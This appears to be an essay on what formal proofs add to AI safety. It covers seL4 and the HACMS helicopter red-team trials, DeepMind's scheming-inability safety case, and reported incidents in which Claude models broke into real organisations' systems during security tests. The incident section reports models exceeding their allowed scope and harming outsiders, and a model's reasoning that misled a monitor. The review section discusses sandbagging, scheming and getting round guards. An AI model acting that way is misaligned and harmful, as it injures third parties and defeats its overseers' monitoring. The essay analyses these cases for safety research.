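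The one flaw was in an unsafe section of CrabbyAVIF, a component that handles images. The compiler doesn't check such sections, so this is where we would expect a flaw from Dougherty's argument. Engineers fixed it before any public release. It could not have harmed users of most devices, because Android's standard memory allocator puts inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory, and a program that tries to access one crashes. Vander Stoep still wants several layers of defence, and this near-miss is a good reason to have them.

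### Verified flight software

The US defence research agency DARPA tested formal methods in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program* describes how researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter before Boeing's engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA hired a "Red Team" of professional hackers to attack both aircraft.

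The engineers proved only some things about the aircraft. They wrote components in languages that rule out certain security flaws and ran them on seL4, a small operating-system core. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program* that seL4's designers proved that its code fully meets its specification, and that the proof rules out several common types of memory error. Developing the code and the proof together, instead of trying to verify finished software, also helped.

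The most important property for the helicopter was separation between subsystems. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how seL4 lets one component communicate with another only where the design allows it. An attacker who takes over the camera software, for example, can't use it to reach the flight controls. This narrowed what the engineers had to argue, because they no longer needed to show that the camera software had no bugs.

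At first, the Red Team could have taken over the Little Bird helicopter almost as easily as a home Wi-Fi network, according to a magazine article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. After engineers rebuilt key parts, the Red Team had six weeks with the aircraft and more access to its computers than a real attacker could expect, but failed to disrupt it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* recounts that in February 2017 the Little Bird flew a mission in Arizona, without the safety pilot touching the controls, to test its protection against cyber attacks in mid-flight.

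In a later demonstration at the hacker conference DEF CON, hackers broke into a conventional quadcopter through its video camera, replaced the encryption keys that protected its radio link, and flew it back to their own base. They could not do the same to the HACMS version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

These trials are better evidence about attackers than the Android figures, because the Red Team was free to look for the weakest point in the software. Breaking in went from easy to something a skilled team could not do in six weeks. That is a large reduction in the risk of hijacking through the aircraft's computers, though a longer attack or a better team might have succeeded. The trials did not measure what share of the total risk to a military helicopter comes through its computers. An enemy can also shoot it down,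 and a legitimate operator can give it a harmful order that the software will carry out correctly.

HACMS also left some electronic routes of attack open. Many drones take their commands through a protocol called MAVLink, which has its own security flaws. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that would threaten both drones built the HACMS way and drones that rely on runtime monitoring alone.

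## A published safety case and four real incidents, sorted by cause

Boeing's engineers did not have to trust the helicopter's camera software, because seL4 kept it away from the flight controls. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead relies on tests, earlier research and threat modelling to argue that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. That makes it a good place to ask what a proof could have added.

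### DeepMind's two-part argument

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to work out one's own circumstances, such as who is monitoring the system, and to make use of them. DeepMind claims that:

1. A misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of the most capable humans.
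2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If H means that the model can cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth and A that it has the awareness, the argument is:

H ⟹ (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore, not H

The logic is valid. Lacking either stealth or awareness is enough for the second claim to hold, so the tests of each ability support it separately.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputes the first claim. An AI without situational awareness could still do harm if its instructions contained the information it needed. An AI without stealth could persuade employees to reduce oversight. If either ability alone might be enough, the first claim becomes H ⟹ (S or A), and DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

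Suppose DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacks each ability, and the two judgements were independent. Its confidence in the conclusion would be 99% if lacking one ability is enough, but only 81% if the model has to lack both. Independence is doubtful because sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests, would undermine both judgements. The reviewers found no proof that this had not happened.

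### What the reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They followed Assurance 2.0. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft at the end. The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. The team then listed ways the model could do harm, weighed the test results and wrote three countercases.

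Several of their objections concern definitions. DeepMind's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the case sets no threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. Anyone writing a formal specification would have had to define both terms.

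The argument addresses only scheming, although the main claim covers every kind of severe harm. The reviewers did not know whether DeepMind also intended to cover mistakes, or people misusing a scheming model. DeepMind's wider safety framework leaves out both mistakes and harm from interactions between AI systems.

Many defeaters remained unresolved. DeepMind had itself pointed out that an AI works faster than a person and may get more chances to do harm, so it might need less stealth. The reviewers added that the case assumes that human oversight works but gives no operational evidence for it.

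The reviewers also described the deployed system as eleven components, including the model's tools and memory, the monitors, and the people who approve its work. DeepMind mainly tested one of these, the language model. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the two abilities on the test tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks them in real use.

The case also expires quickly. DeepMind limits it to the model's immediate successors within four months, and developers keep improving models' planning and awareness of context because customers want them. Moon and Varshney's proof does not expire in this way.

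The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit for a public document of its type and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it only as research.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight keeps employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which a single accepted change did great damage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

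Neither accident involved stealth. Only CrowdStrike's loss meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, because Knight Capital's was below their $1 billion threshold. But one example is enough to refute the claim that ordinary oversight always prevents severe harm.

Authorized people made both changes, which supports the view that the main danger lies in claims that no proof covers. But a proof that no update file, however faulty, could make CrowdStrike's program crash Windows would have prevented the outage. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so a verified guard that halted trading at a loss of $20 million could have stopped the losses after about two minutes. In both cases, as with the 737 MAX, someone would have had to think of the requirement beforehand.

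### Which harm pathways a boundary proof would remove

The reviewers listed ways a model working inside Google could lead to severe harm, and judged how plausible most of them were. The table groups these, with an assessment of whether a proof like Moon and Varshney's, about a guard between the AI and the outside world, would remove each one.

| Pathway | Plausibility, according to the reviewers | Would a boundary proof remove it? | Reason or condition |
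|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds subtle flaws to the code of safety tools | Low to moderate | No | Submitting code is an allowed action |
| The model changes cloud settings to leave gaps in logs or open network routes | Low to moderate | Under an assumption | The policy covers every setting that matters |
| The model skews the data used to train robots | Low to moderate | No | Labelling data is an allowed action |
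| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | High | No | The AI does nothing forbidden |
| The model attacks power or water supplies, financial systems or Google's services | Medium | Under an assumption | Every route to these systems passes through the guard |
| The model disables safeguards on other AI systems | Medium to high | Under an assumption | The model can reach the safeguards only through the guard |
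| The model alters messages to government clients | Low to medium | Under an assumption | Writing those messages is not part of its job |
| The model helps outsiders make a biological weapon | Low | Under an assumption | It cannot contact outsiders, directly or through staff |
| A researcher gives a test agent too much access and an open internet connection | Moderate | Under an assumption | A guard still controls that connection |
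| A coding agent's faulty change passes review and causes an outage | Moderate | No | An authorised person approved it |
| A security agent's repair opens a new weakness | Moderate | No | Submitting the repair is an allowed action |
| The model talks an employee into giving it more access | Not rated separately | No | The guard does not interpret messages |
| Many copies of the model combine their limited permissions | Not rated | Under an assumption | One policy tracks what all the copies do together |

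A boundary proof would remove seven of the thirteen pathways, but only under an assumption, and would not affect the other six. Without an assumption it would remove none, because the theorem covers only what the verified loop does and each pathway ends in harm outside that loop.

Counting rows does not give f, the share of the risk a proof could reach, because the pathways are not equally likely or equally harmful. The reviewers' ratings don't determine f either. The reviewers thought over-reliance on AI was highly plausible without strong oversight, and a boundary proof does nothing about it. They also gave one of the higher ratings to disabling safeguards, which a proof could prevent if its assumption held.

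Most of the seven conditional rows assume that the AI has no route around the guard. The company can concentrate its checks on that assumption, but a single mistake could reopen several pathways at once. The reviewers' scenario of the badly configured test environment, published in April 2026, describes such a mistake. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed that something similar had happened to its own models.

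### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The company found the break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it searched. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

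In all four incidents, the model was taking a security test that the same outside partner had built. The task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

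| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet investigated this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
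| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Concluded that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September it withdrew this description as too strong, because it had relied on what the models said they believed. Anthropic now says that the configuration error was the immediate cause, and that the models then also failed by ignoring or misreading evidence that the targets were real and pursuing their task recklessly.

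Each incident required both an open connection and a model that would attack through it, just as the car crash required both a distracted driver and a missing automatic brake. Removing either would have prevented the incident, so if a report can list only one cause, either would fit.

Closing the connection would have been more dependable than replacing the model. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Replacing Mythos 5 with either one would reduce the rate by a factor of about 2.5, while closing the connection would eliminate harm to outsiders. These rates are uncertain because the test tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly identified it as a simulation.

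The incident with Mythos 5 also exposed a weakness in monitoring. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The AI's words had misled an overseer, although this one was a program whose input Anthropic could control. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

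### Whether a proof of isolation would have helped

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test machines had been isolated as it intended. Whether a proof would have ensured this depends on what it was about. Engineers might have proved any of three claims:

1. *The isolation software follows its settings.* Whatever the model does, a connection leaves the test environment only if the settings allow it. This could have been true throughout, because the settings allowed internet access.
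2. *Correct settings keep the model in.* If the settings block every outside connection, the model cannot make one. This could also have been true, but its condition was false, so it guaranteed nothing about these tests.
3. *The installed settings are correct.* On this machine, at this moment, the settings allow no outside connection except to the service that runs the model. This was false, so an attempt to prove it would have failed and exposed the error before the test began.

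The misconfiguration would therefore have made the first two proofs useless without making either theorem false. Moon and Varshney's guarantee has the same weakness, because it assumes that nothing bypasses the loop. Only verifying the third claim would have prevented the incidents, and a program could do that quickly without a deep theorem about the isolation software.

Even the third check depends on unproven claims that it reads the settings of the machine in use rather than those in a plan, that it covers every network connection, and that the people running it agree on what "isolated" means. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. If the partner had written a specification that permitted internet access, the check would have passed.

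Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants internet access off by default, and it wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, argues that this isn't enough because agents can change the systems they use, so the boundary must be verified while the agent is running.

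In the July incident, OpenAI's agents left their test environment by exploiting flaws in its package registry. The environment's design allowed them to use the registry, so checking the settings at the start would have missed the problem. A proof about the registry's code might have prevented it. According to Raftari, the Gemini incidents at three organisations, which became public in September, involved an unintended internet route and so resemble Anthropic's. Less was publicly known about the Gemini incidents because Google had not published a technical report.

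The Anthropic incidents thus began with a false residual claim, as critics of proofs would expect, but a program could have checked that claim. It would have become part of f once somebody thought to specify it.

### How much four incidents can show

Suppose the four incidents were independent. All four came through a configuration error, but that would show with 95% confidence only that such errors cause at least 47% of incidents of this type. If the true share were 47%, four out of four would still occur about 5% of the time:

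0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.05

The four incidents weren't independent, because the same partner built all four tests. They are closer to one failure than to four, and a single observation would put the lower limit at 5%.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching for runs in which a model had reached the internet, so it was bound to find failures of isolation. The search would have missed a model that misled a member of staff from inside a sealed environment. We therefore can't tell from these incidents whether persuasion or misuse is a larger danger than weak isolation.

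These figures also can't be used to estimate how likely a model with open access is to attack someone, because the 141,006 runs were those in which a model could have reached the internet, and Anthropic did not report how many had an open connection. When the company reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary. It did find several configuration errors, but none led to a break-in outside.

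In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) verified a larger set of 244 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, including incidents from ordinary use. Of the 72 that caused harm in the real world, 62 (86%) had no attacker. In these cases, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that a live website also used. This suggests that the accident model fits most known harm from today's agents. But striking failures are more likely to be reported, and victims may never discover a successful attack.

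### Whether companies will make high-assurance cases at all

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in early 2025 that companies will probably never write a high-assurance safety case, the kind in which these shares would matter most. Such a case would be a thorough, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Greenblatt suggests limiting that risk to 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, Greenblatt puts the chance that they succeed in making such a case at under 20%.

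Part of the difficulty is security, because the company would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable state hackers. The other main difficulty is ruling out scheming. Greenblatt thinks that even very favourable evidence might leave a 3% chance that the AI is scheming. Getting from there to 0.25% requires another argument that cuts the risk about twelvefold, for instance by showing that a scheming AI could not get past the safeguards around it:

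3% × P(the AI gets past the safeguards) ≤ 0.25%

The safeguards would have to hold in about eleven cases out of twelve. A verified guard could provide much of this protection if every way the AI could do harm crossed the guarded boundary. But a scheming AI would look for a way around it, and a boundary proof leaves six of the thirteen pathways in the table open. Greenblatt sees roughly a 40% chance that such controls couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive.

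Greenblatt also doubts that a company would stop development because it couldn't make the safety case. A pause might last many years, and competitors would carry on. Greenblatt thinks a company that is more careful than its rivals often shouldn't pause, because it can use its own AI to reduce the risks others create. Researchers should therefore prefer tests that could produce clear evidence of danger over tests that are useful only for a safety case.

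If Greenblatt is right, a proof that halves the risk is worth having when the company will deploy the system anyway, even if the safety case remains far from complete. But someone who wants proofs mainly because they promise high assurance has less reason to expect companies to use them to achieve it.

Companies' publications so far fit Greenblatt's forecast. METR summarized Anthropic's 2025 report, which set no limit in advance, as arguing that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

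Outside reviews vary in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. The review of Google's case involved even less access to the developer.

Companies that build products on these models get even less. Several months after the DeepMind review, Barrett and colleagues considered a robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its code. The manufacturer would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in its own safety case, but developers do not currently supply one. The company with the maintenance agent is in the same position and has to rely on its own tests and the controls it puts around the model.
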